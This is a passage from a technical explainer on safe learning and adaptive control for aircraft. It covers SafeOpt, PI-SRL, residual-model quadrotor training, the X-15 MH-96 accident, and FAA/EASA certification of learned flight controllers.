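| B, after tests of similar settings | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.6 | Yes |

B looks better than A from the start, but too little is known about it. The program has to test settings near B until the uncertainty falls to 0.2 or less. B passes only if its predicted score is still about 0.9 at that point.

SafeOpt is a form of Bayesian optimisation, but ordinary Bayesian optimisation instead picks the setting with the highest plausible score. That score is 1.5 for B and 1.0 for A, so it would fly B immediately. On the AR.Drone, it would have started with gains that push the drone away from its target.

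Many settings may pass the rule at once, and SafeOpt considers only those that could be the best or where a good result would make some forbidden setting acceptable. It then flies the one with the most uncertain score. That setting usually lies at the edge of the allowed region, so the region grows quickly.

### Thirty flights with the AR.Drone

The program tuned two gains, which set how strongly the drone responded to its position error and its speed along one horizontal axis. The controller used these gains to calculate a pitch angle, and the manufacturer's onboard software, whose workings the team didn't know, tilted the drone to that angle. Separate controllers handled height, heading and the other horizontal axis, and overhead cameras measured the drone's motion.

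In each test, the drone had five seconds to move to a point one metre away. The score penalised position error, speed, tilt, rotation and large commands. The program could choose from 10,000 combinations of gains, some of which would certainly have crashed the drone. Both gains started at −0.4, which made the drone slow to settle but stable. Lowering them further would have made it unstable.

After 30 tests, totaling 150 seconds of scored flight, the program had found gains that gave a fast, smooth response, and no test had scored below the threshold. The first few tests stayed close to the starting gains, later ones spread across the allowed region, and the last ones clustered around the best gains.

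The threshold must be slightly below the starting controller's score, because otherwise no neighbouring setting could pass. Berkenkamp and colleagues describe a margin of 5%, but their printed formula puts the starting controller just below the threshold. This is probably a mistake, since they treat that controller as safe.

Even with a multiple of 2, a test can fail. If the Gaussian process describes the scores correctly, a setting that only just passes has a 2.3% chance of scoring below the threshold. In thirty independent tests of such settings, there is a 50% chance of at least one score below the threshold. Most settings pass by a wider margin, though, and a score just below the threshold means poor flying, not necessarily a crash.

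The score is also an imperfect measure of danger. A controller with high gains may have a small average error and still overshoot, and a 40-centimetre overshoot causes a crash if there is a wall 30 centimetres beyond the target. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, therefore separated safety from performance. Their version predicts any number of safety quantities, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle during the flight, and a setting must pass the rule for each. They used it to tune a quadrotor's controller for different flying speeds, and results at one speed helped predict which settings would be safe at another.

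### When scores change faster than assumed

SafeOpt can judge an untried setting only by assuming that similar settings have similar scores. The designer expresses this assumption as a length-scale, which is how much a gain can change before the score may be very different. Berkenkamp and colleagues used 0.05.

Suppose the program has one exact measurement of 0.8 and the threshold is 0.5. The Gaussian process is the same type the team used, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 before any test. With a length-scale of 0.05, the rule allows gains up to about 0.009 away from the tested one, which is roughly one step on the team's grid. With a length-scale of 0.2, it allows gains up to 0.035 away.

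If 0.05 is correct and the designer enters 0.2, the program takes steps four times too long. The score may fall below the threshold within one of those steps, and the program would detect this only by flying there. Akametalu and colleagues' drone could detect during a flight that its bound was wrong and retreat, whereas SafeOpt makes its decision before take-off.

Scores can change especially fast near the edge of stability. A small change in a gain may separate an oscillation that halves every second, and so shrinks to 3% of its size after five seconds, from one that doubles every second and grows 32-fold. A slow instability, however, may hardly affect the score of a short test. An oscillation that grows by 5% a second is only 28% larger after five seconds, but it would eventually crash the drone on a longer flight.

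A designer can be cautious by assuming a short length-scale and large noise, but SafeOpt then needs more flights. Even with the right assumptions, it finds only the best setting it can reach safely. If a band of unstable gains separates the starting controller from a better one, SafeOpt will never reach the better one.

The method also suits controllers with few settings. With 100 values per gain, a grid over two gains has 10,000 combinations, while a grid over six has a trillion.

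### Small random changes to a safe baseline

García and Fernández's algorithm, PI-SRL (Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning), starts with a baseline controller that flies safely but not well. It first learns to imitate this controller, then explores by changing individual commands.

The program stores example states with the baseline's command in each. In a new state it uses the command from the most similar example. When it simply recorded the baseline on the simulated helicopter from the 2009 Reinforcement Learning Competition, the imitation crashed constantly, even with 600,000 examples from 100 flights, because its small errors led it into states that it had no examples for.

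García and Fernández solved this by measuring the distance from the current state to the nearest stored example. If the distance is below a limit, the state counts as known and the imitation flies the aircraft. Otherwise the baseline takes over, and the program stores its command as a new example. After enough flights, the imitation handled almost every step without crashing.

The program then adds a small random amount to each command in known states and keeps handing control to the baseline in unknown ones. It learns only from flights that score within 5% of the best so far, or better. From those flights, it adopts an altered command only if the result was better than expected, so one bad flight can't spoil the policy.

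The designer starts with a very small size for the random changes, σ, and raises it until the policy is good or the damage becomes too great. The table shows results over 5,000 simulated flights, averaged over ten runs. The last column compares the average penalty per flight, including flights during learning, with that of the imitated baseline.

| Method | Crashes | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
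| Random changes, σ = 0.0009 | None | 42% |
| Random changes, σ = 0.009 | Few | 18% |
| Method that won the 2009 competition | Significantly more | 17% |

At σ = 0.0009, the helicopter more than halved its penalty without crashing. Getting close to the best known performance required accepting some crashes, and raising σ to 0.09 added crashes without improving the flying. García and Fernández consider it impossible to avoid every accident while exploring beyond the baseline. They tested the method only in simulation, and a run of 5,000 ten-minute flights would take a real helicopter 833 hours.

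The helicopter was a favourable case because hovering well keeps it far from the limits that count as a crash. In a simulated parking task, by contrast, the shortest route ran close to an obstacle, and at the noise level that gave the best score, the car crashed in an average of 79 out of 500 attempts. A helicopter learning a fast manoeuvre near the edge of its flight envelope would probably be more like the car.

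The distance to the nearest example measures familiarity, and a familiar state can still be one command away from a crash. García and Fernández list detecting such states as future work. The distance limit can also be too large, in which case the program treats unfamiliar states as known and keeps flying when it should hand over control. The method therefore depends on a smoothness assumption much like SafeOpt's, that similar commands in similar states have similar effects.

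Conditions can also change after the program has learned to imitate the baseline. In the parking task, tripling the random disturbance in the steering made the car hit the wall repeatedly, even though the program was adding no exploration. A helicopter that learned to copy its baseline in calm air could have the same trouble in wind.

### Learning the error of a simple model

Ren and colleagues improved the flying of a real 192-gram quadrotor far more quickly, partly because their program learned a model. The drone started with a cautious policy trained for a few seconds on a simple model. The policy commands a total thrust and three rotation rates, and a ready-made, well-tuned controller on the drone adjusts the motors to produce them.

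In the simple model, thrust and gravity are the only forces, and the drone rotates exactly as commanded. The program adds a residual model, a learned correction to the simple one:

acceleration = c·n − g + a_res

rotation rate = ω_cmd + ω_res

Here c is the commanded thrust divided by the drone's mass, n is the direction the rotors push, g is gravity, and ω_cmd is the commanded rotation rate. A neural network computes the corrections a_res and ω_res from the drone's position, velocity, orientation and current command.

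With a 60-gram payload attached, the drone weighs 252 grams. A command of 9.8 metres per second squared, which used to make it hover, now produces only 7.5, so the network has to learn an a_res of about −2.3. The policy can then learn to command 12.9 to hover. The shortfall grows to 4.8 at a command of 20, so the network needs the command as an input. It also receives the position, which lets it learn that a fan disturbs the air in one part of the room.

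The program trains only on recent flight data, unlike NASA's Learn-to-Fly software. It predicts the next state from each recorded one and reduces the difference between that prediction and what the cameras measured. It also limits how sharply the correction can change between similar inputs.

The program then uses the corrected model to improve the policy. It predicts short flights from the latest measured state, because prediction errors compound over longer ones. It also calculates how each number in the policy affects the reward. Sun and colleagues' simulator used the same kind of calculation.

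Each round takes about nine seconds on a powerful graphics processor on the ground, three for the residual model and six for the policy. Meanwhile, the drone keeps flying with its previous policy, which therefore has to handle any sudden change in flight for several seconds.

### Letting the speed follow the tracking error

Ren and colleagues' drone follows a fixed path, and the program adjusts how fast it flies by changing a time scale, α. Halving α doubles the speed at every point and quadruples the acceleration. Raising the peak speed from 2.0 to 7.3 metres a second this way takes about 13 times the acceleration, so the first policy could not have come close to following the path at the final speed.

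The program chooses α by reducing this quantity:

J(α) = λ_speed·α + λ_safe·Σ Ψ(E_k(α) − E_th)

- λ_speed·α rewards a shorter timetable.
- E_k(α) is the tracking error at step k, the difference between where the drone is and where the timetable says it should be.
- E_th is the error the designers accept, which was 0.35 metres in the simulated comparisons.
- Ψ(z) = ln(1 + e^(κz))/κ is a penalty that is almost zero well below the threshold and rises steadily above it. The designers choose κ, which sets how sharp the bend is.
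- λ_safe sets the weight of that penalty.

With κ = 20 per metre, an assumed value, the push to slow down at each step varies with the error as follows.

| Tracking error | Push to slow down, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|
| 0.10 m | 0.7% |
| 0.25 m | 12% |
| 0.35 m | 50% |
| 0.45 m | 88% |

A drone that follows its path closely speeds up, because almost nothing offsets the reward for a shorter timetable. As the error approaches the threshold, the incentive to slow down grows until it balances that reward, and the speed settles. If a payload or a gust increases the error, the drone slows down again.

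Adjusting α requires an estimate of how the error would have differed at another speed. The aircraft cannot fly the same moment twice, so the program applies the corrected model to the recorded flight to estimate the effect of a slightly faster or slower timetable. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, which is another reason to widen the limits gradually.

The drone is penalised for exceeding the threshold but can still do so. Like SafeOpt's score, the threshold also measures danger indirectly, since an error of 0.35 metres that is harmless in an empty room may cause a crash beside a wall.

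### What the flights showed

The drone's peak speed rose from 2.0 to 7.3 metres a second in about 100 seconds of flight back and forth along a straight line, and from 2.2 to 7.2 around a figure of eight. *Learning on the Fly*, an earlier method that also adapts a policy in flight, typically stayed at 1 to 2 metres a second, according to Ren and colleagues.

The table compares the final lap times with the fastest ones that calculations allow for an ideal drone without delays.

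| | Figure of eight | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 2.60 s | 2.30 s |
| Ideal, with the same command limits | 2.24 s | 1.49 s |
| Ideal, limited only by the rotors | 2.02 s | 1.42 s |

The learned policy was 16% slower than the ideal on the figure of eight and 54% slower on the straight line, where the drone has to reverse abruptly and delays matter more. By the end, it was persistently commanding the fastest rotation the interface allowed, 6 radians a second, or just under one turn a second. A lap limited only by the rotors would need more than 28 radians a second. The designers' limit on commands therefore kept the drone well within what its motors could do, which probably helped keep the learning safe.

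The team also tested the drone with the 60-gram payload attached, with the propeller tips clipped, and with both changes together. In each case the tracking error was large at first and dropped sharply after one update of the residual model. The drone then sped up again, but reached a lower top speed than before. In a simulated inspection of three landmarks, with wind from a real fan, the motion time fell from 12 to 7 seconds after about two minutes of learning.

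The drone flew the mock inspection in reality, but Ren and colleagues used computer simulation to find out which parts of the method mattered. They removed the residual model, the restart from the measured state, or both. Every version kept its tracking error below 0.35 metres, and the complete method had the shortest lap time. In a simulated wind of 5 metres a second, the version without the residual model did not get past 4.7 metres a second, while the complete one reached 6.8.

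All the versions in these comparisons kept the adjustable time scale, because no rival method could learn at such speeds without it. The experiments therefore show that a better model lets the drone fly faster, but not how many crashes the time scale prevents. Ren and colleagues call their system reliable but don't report how many times it flew or crashed.

The method needs fast, accurate measurements of the drone's state, which came from a motion-capture system. It changes only the drone's speed along a path, so it cannot steer around an obstacle. The program also learns its corrections from the flight data it collects while following the path, so the model is poor near the edge of the flight envelope. Ren and colleagues suggest exploring those regions deliberately but safely in future work.

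### Human demonstrations as a start

A person can serve as the first controller. In *Human Demonstrations for Fast and Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Schonebaum, Junell and van Kampen (2017) gave a learning program recordings of a human operator and then let it continue on its own. Unlike Abbeel and Ng's program, it estimated the value of each action directly instead of building a dynamics model.

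The quadrotor task was a simplified two-dimensional simulation in which the drone carried a load on a cable and had to swing it up and drop it into a basket. Hitting a wall or swinging the cable into the rotors counted as a crash. Across 30,000 attempts, learning that started from demonstrations had 10% to 50% fewer crashes than learning that started from nothing.

The program without demonstrations began to crash more often after about 10,000 attempts, even as its other results improved. Early on, its random actions often dropped the load at once, which ended the attempt before it could crash. Later it held on to the load for longer and had more time to hit a wall. A falling crash count early in learning can therefore be due only to short attempts.

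Schonebaum and colleagues compared five sets of demonstrations on a separate task, swinging up a pendulum. The most useful set came from an operator who tried to explore widely while the computer replaced a third of the commands with random ones. Recordings of someone performing the task well were significantly less useful, because they covered few states and contained long runs of the same command.

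On a real aircraft, randomly replacing a third of a pilot's commands could cause a crash, which the demonstrations were meant to prevent. The simulated quadrotor could not tip over because the program commanded its sideways acceleration directly.

Demonstrations also help only at the start. García and Fernández argue that initial knowledge alone cannot prevent accidents during later exploration, so they keep the baseline available throughout. Schonebaum and colleagues' program had no such backup, which may explain why it still crashed the aircraft.

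### Where the first safe controller comes from

Berkenkamp and colleagues say that safe but poor starting settings often come from a simulation or from knowledge of the machine. The manufacturer's software also kept their AR.Drone level. Ren and colleagues could train a usable first policy in seconds because the onboard controller already handled the fastest part of the problem. García and Fernández accept a human or a hand-written controller as a starting point, but warn that some tasks have neither.

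They also tested what happens when the first controller isn't safe. Starting from a policy that occasionally crashed the simulated helicopter, their program still learned to fly nearly as well as possible, but it crashed more often while learning. Starting from one that crashed on almost every flight, it improved somewhat and then stopped improving.

A cautious starting controller is hardest to find for an unstable aircraft, because weak control lets it crash. Suppose the tilt θ doubles every half second without control, as in the earlier example, so that its acceleration is about 1.9θ. A controller that pushes back with less than 1.9θ only delays the crash. Delays in the motors and sensors also set an upper limit, since a controller that reacts too strongly to old information makes the aircraft oscillate. The first setting has to lie between these two limits, and SafeOpt cannot find it,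 because SafeOpt needs a safe setting before its first test.

Blaha and colleagues' method of identifying an unfamiliar drone in mid-air is one way to start with a quadrotor, but a fixed-wing aircraft or a helicopter would need equations of a different form.

The policy that Lambert and colleagues' Crazyflie learned from scratch could be another starting point, although its flights still often failed. García and Fernández's results suggest that a program could improve on such a policy, but only on an aircraft that can survive more crashes.

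## Safety pilots, automatic takeover and certification for larger aircraft

A few extra crashes may be acceptable on a 27-gram drone if they lead to a better policy, but not on an aircraft that carries people, flies over them or costs millions of dollars. Teams that test a new controller on such an aircraft restrict where it can fly and keep a person or a second controller ready to take over. Before the aircraft enters service, its makers also have to convince a regulator that it is safe.

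### Cages, tethers and altitude floors

A net or cage around the test area keeps a drone away from people, but the drone can still hit the floor or the net. The enclosure also has to leave room for the manoeuvre. At its top speed of 7.3 metres a second, Ren and colleagues' quadrotor would cross a 10-metre cage in 1.4 seconds. A jet needs empty airspace instead, because at 200 metres a second it can be 12 kilometres away a minute after losing its radio link.

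A tether stops a drone from flying off, and a line from above can also catch it when it falls. But the line also changes how the drone flies. A drone that lifts its tether off the ground carries more weight the higher it climbs, and 60 grams of line would raise the hover thrust as much as the payload in Ren and colleagues' tests. A program that learns on a tether therefore has to relearn part of its model when the tether comes off.

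An altitude floor is the height at which the test team ends the experiment and recovers the aircraft. It has to allow for the height lost during the recovery. An aeroplane pulling out of a dive follows roughly a circle of radius v²/(g(n − 1)), where v is its speed and n is its lift as a multiple of its weight. At 200 metres a second and n = 5, the radius is about 1,020 metres, and pulling out of a 45° dive takes about 300 metres of height. The aeroplane also loses 141 metres for every second before the pull-out begins, so a pilot who takes two seconds to react needs almost 600 metres in total, and more if the aeroplane is upside down and must first roll upright.

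### A pilot with a switch

The Stanford helicopters and NASA's E1 both had a pilot on the ground who could take control at any time with a switch.

Before using the switch, the pilot has to notice the problem and decide that the controller won't correct it. Suppose the pilot notices a tilt at 10° and the tilt doubles every half second, as in the earlier example. The tilt will be 20° if the pilot takes over after half a second, 40° after one second, and 80° after a second and a half. A program that reacts in a tenth of a second would take over at 11.5°.

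The pilot also has to recognise that something is wrong, and a controller that corrects every disturbance can hide the signs. In *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, Thompson and Welsh describe this effect in the X-15, a rocket-powered research aeroplane. In an ordinary aeroplane, the pilot has to pull the stick back further as the speed drops. One version of the X-15 held its attitude automatically, so the pilot got no such warning, and the aeroplane felt solid until it went out of control.

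### The X-15's adaptive controller

A B-52 bomber released the X-15 at 45,000 feet (13.7 kilometres). The X-15's engine then took it to several times the speed of sound or to the edge of space, and it glided back to land. The third of the programme's three X-15s, the X-15-3, used a controller called the MH-96 that changed its own gains in flight. By the definition that Snyder and colleagues use, this was adaptive control rather than learning, because the controller kept no memory of past experience. But according to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the controller's designers did not need accurate prior knowledge of the aeroplane's aerodynamics, so its record is relevant to aircraft that learn without a model.

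The control surfaces have almost no effect at high altitude, but their effect grows quickly as the aeroplane returns to the atmosphere, so the controller needs high gains at first and lower ones later. The MH-96 found its gains from the behaviour of the control loop rather than from airspeed or air pressure. It raised each gain until the loop began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability, and then kept the oscillation below a set size. For example, if the loop becomes unstable when the gain multiplied by the effectiveness of the surfaces reaches 10, the gain settles near 0.5 when the effectiveness is 20 and near 0.25 when it is 40, and the aeroplane responds in much the same way in both cases.

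The controller could compensate for large errors in the designers' knowledge of the aeroplane. In a simulator, engineers changed the aeroplane's stability so much that nobody could fly it without the controller, but it still handled acceptably with it. In flight, the team coated one half of the tail with about 1.3 centimetres of experimental material, and this did not affect handling.

The method depended on measuring one small oscillation correctly. Electrical noise, turbulence and the pilot's stick movements contain vibrations at the same frequency. The controller treated these as a sign of instability and lowered the gain too far. A large, slow signal saturated the electronics and hid the oscillation, so the controller kept raising the gain until the loop became unstable.

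An unstable oscillation grows until the control surfaces reach their maximum speed, which was 26° a second on the X-15. At that speed, they took 1.2 seconds to cover the controller's full 30° range, so they lagged behind the commands and their late corrections kept the oscillation going in what engineers call a limit cycle. The X-15 used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, so a saturated pitch command could leave no capacity for roll control. On two flights, the aeroplane briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

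Limit cycles can also occur without adaptive control. Tremant (1962), in *Operational Experiences and Characteristics of the X-15 Flight Control System*, reported one, mainly in roll, with the X-15's simpler original stability system.

### The accident of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams was flying the X-15-3 on its 65th flight, which carried several experiments to a planned height of about 250,000 feet (76 kilometres). The team was operating one of them, a moving probe in a wingtip pod, for the first time on a high-altitude flight. The times in the table come from Barshi and Statler's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

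| Time after release | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 min 0 s | The probe's motor begins to arc and disturbs the electrical system for almost three minutes |
| 1 min 21 s | Adams reports warning lights for a computer and his instruments |
| 1 min 33 s | He rocks the wings for an experiment, and the nose begins to drift to the right |
| 2 min 21 s | He reports losing the pitch and roll dampers |
| 2 min 58 s | He switches to manual control of the small rockets that steer the aeroplane in thin air |
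| 3 min 54 s | He reports a spin |
| 4 min 23 s | The spin ends in an inverted 45° dive |
| 4 min 30 s | The MH-96 enters a limit cycle |
| 4 min 47 s | The aeroplane begins to break up |

Adams died in the crash. According to Barshi and Statler, the loads from the oscillating control surfaces destroyed the aeroplane 17 seconds after the limit cycle began. The spin had already ended. They think the limit cycle would probably not have happened if Adams had disengaged the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, as he was supposed to.

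They trace the accident to managers who did not consider experimental equipment critical to flight and so did not require environmental tests of it. They also blame the aeroplane's design and the ground controllers for failing to warn Adams that his controls and instruments might be unreliable. His main attitude instrument had two modes, and he seems to have responded to it as if it were in the other mode. He had no reliable backup for the information it showed.

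The ground team had evidence of trouble from the first minute. The aeroplane's data became erratic, and its height and speed readings no longer agreed with the radar. One member of the team reported that Adams seemed to have a control problem. The flight controller still told Adams he was in good shape 36 seconds before Adams reported the spin. Barshi and Statler conclude that the flight could very likely have been recovered if the ground team had ended the mission when the malfunctions became clear.

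The original inquiry also named vertigo as a contributing factor, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*. The inquiry recommended screening future X-15 pilots for vertigo and showing the aeroplane's heading in the control room. Barshi and Statler call vertigo's role speculation. They found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams's flying during the climb or the experiments.

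*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only one in aerospace to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. One accident can't show that adaptive controllers are more dangerous than others, and a faulty experiment and several human errors also contributed to this one. But it does show that a human supervisor can miss a problem that is already visible in the data.

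The MH-96 also had automatic monitors that could disconnect a channel whose electronics had failed, but the limit cycle could start without any such failure. To catch it, a monitor would have had to check the motion of the control surfaces, and it would have needed a backup to hand control to. Switching the system off could also have been fatal, because NASA thought a return from high altitude was unlikely to succeed without any automatic damping. The MH-96 did include fixed-gain channels that NASA considered good enough for an emergency.

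### Learned controllers on jets

The US Air Force has since flown learned controllers on full-size jets. In December 2022 these controllers flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 that had earlier carried a controller designed to adapt to damage. The X-62A has two seats, so a pilot on board can take over. On 25 July 2023 the same algorithms flew the XQ-58A Valkyrie for three hours over a military test range in Florida. The Valkyrie is an uncrewed jet about 9 metres long with a top speed above Mach 0.9.

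These policies did not learn to fly from scratch in the air. Mobility Engineering's *AI Algorithms Fly Uncrewed XQ-58A Valkyrie Drone for Three Hour Sortie* reports that they were developed over millions of hours of simulation, X-62A flights and ground tests, some of which connected the XQ-58A's hardware to a simulator. A million hours is 114 years, so almost all of those hours must have been simulated. The approach resembles the simulator training of small quadrotors, but adds flights on a crewed aircraft before the uncrewed one.

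Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who headed AI testing for the Air Force, said the flight "proved out a multi-layer safety framework". The article does not describe the layers or say whether any had to intervene. A three-hour flight without an accident is good evidence that the preparation was sound, but it is very little evidence of how often the controller would fail.

Run-time assurance, a common design for automatic protection, pairs a simple monitor with a backup controller. Engineers can analyse the monitor thoroughly even if they can't do the same for the learned policy. The backup still has to be able to recover the aircraft, and the one on the simulated helicopter in the 2009 Reinforcement Learning Competition failed to do so.

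*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a final report from June 2026, assesses run-time assurance along with other methods. It concludes that safety-critical systems still need significant advances in safety assurance and certification, and recommends new standards written for AI.

### Learned and learning systems

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first published in August 2024, distinguishes learned AI from learning AI. A learned system is trained before it enters service and then stays the same, so its designers can test the exact version that will fly. They may collect data in service and train an improved version, but that version has to go through safety assurance again.

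A learning system keeps changing in service, so nobody can approve each version. The FAA therefore says the safety case has to cover the learning process itself. The system might learn something false and become less safe than it was when approved. The FAA treats this as a research topic and suggests it may need new rules, such as continuous monitoring or repeated certification.

By this distinction, a quadrotor policy that trains in simulation and then flies unchanged is learned AI. Ren and colleagues' drone would be learning AI, because its policy changed about every nine seconds in flight. A controller that SafeOpt tunes during test flights could count as learned if its makers froze the gains before putting it into service.

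Even a frozen policy is difficult to certify. Engineers normally derive requirements for each part of an aircraft from requirements for the whole, then check that every part of the design meets one of them. A neural network has thousands of parameters, or many more, and none of them corresponds to a requirement. Engineers also have trouble listing the ways the network could fail. The FAA suggests extensively stress testing the learned component, then testing the complete system and aircraft.

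The FAA wants to gain experience with these methods in experimental aircraft and small drones, where failures do less harm, before applying them to passenger flights. It also assigns responsibility for a learned system's behaviour to its designer, and advises against describing one as if it were a person. Pilots need to know how a system can malfunction, and its malfunctions may be nothing like human mistakes.

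The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI systems by the role a person plays. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work with one, and Level 3 covers advanced automation, where the person may be far away or absent. A frozen policy and one that keeps learning could both be Level 3, so the level alone does not determine how to certify them.

EASA (2026) extended its draft guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, and accepted comments until 12 August 2026. Its formal rules are at an earlier stage. The first proposal, from November 2025, prepares for Levels 1 and 2 (Aviación al Día, 2025, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*). A second, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). In its roadmap,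 EASA expects fully autonomous airliners around 2050, while the FAA's roadmap gives no dates (Weitering, 2024, *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*).

### What flights without a crash can prove

If an aircraft crashes with probability p on each flight, its chance of completing n flights without crashing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. For large n, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 20 ≈ 3.

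| Flights without a crash | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 64 | 4.6% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A drone that completes 300 flights without a crash may still have a crash rate as high as one in 100 flights. The X-15-3 had made 64 flights with the MH-96 before the accident. Even with that record, the risk of losing the aeroplane could have been as high as one in 22 per flight.

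The rule also assumes that the risk is the same on every flight. The X-15-3's last flight was different because the aircraft carried the probe that caused the electrical disturbance. No number of flights without the probe could have measured that risk.

For large transport aircraft, regulators aim for no more than about one catastrophic failure of a given kind in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure, which is 342 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night. If one failure occurred, the test would need about 4.7 billion hours.

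Simulation can provide many more hours, but three million simulated hours without a failure would only support a claim of at most one failure per million hours, which is a thousand times the target rate. The result would also apply only to failures that the simulator can reproduce. For example, a simulator of the X-15's aerodynamics would not have included an arcing motor in a wingtip pod.

Continued learning makes safety harder to show statistically, because hours flown with one version are weaker evidence about the next. If a policy changes every nine seconds, each version can fly at most nine seconds without a crash, which by the same rule can't rule out a rate of one crash every three seconds. Evidence from earlier versions helps only if engineers can show that an update never makes the controller much worse.

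Engineers of conventional aircraft reach the billion-hour target by combining tests with analysis and independent backups. If a learned controller needed rescuing once in 1,000 hours, its backup could fail in only one rescue in a million to meet the target. Showing that by testing would take three million successful rescues. NASA's E1 had six successful takeovers. If the controller needed rescuing only once in 100,000 hours, the test would take 30,000 successful rescues.

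This calculation works only if the failures are independent, so that whatever makes the learned controller fail does not also disable the monitor or the backup. On the X-15, one arcing motor disturbed the adaptive controller, the pilot's instruments and the data sent to the ground team at the same time.
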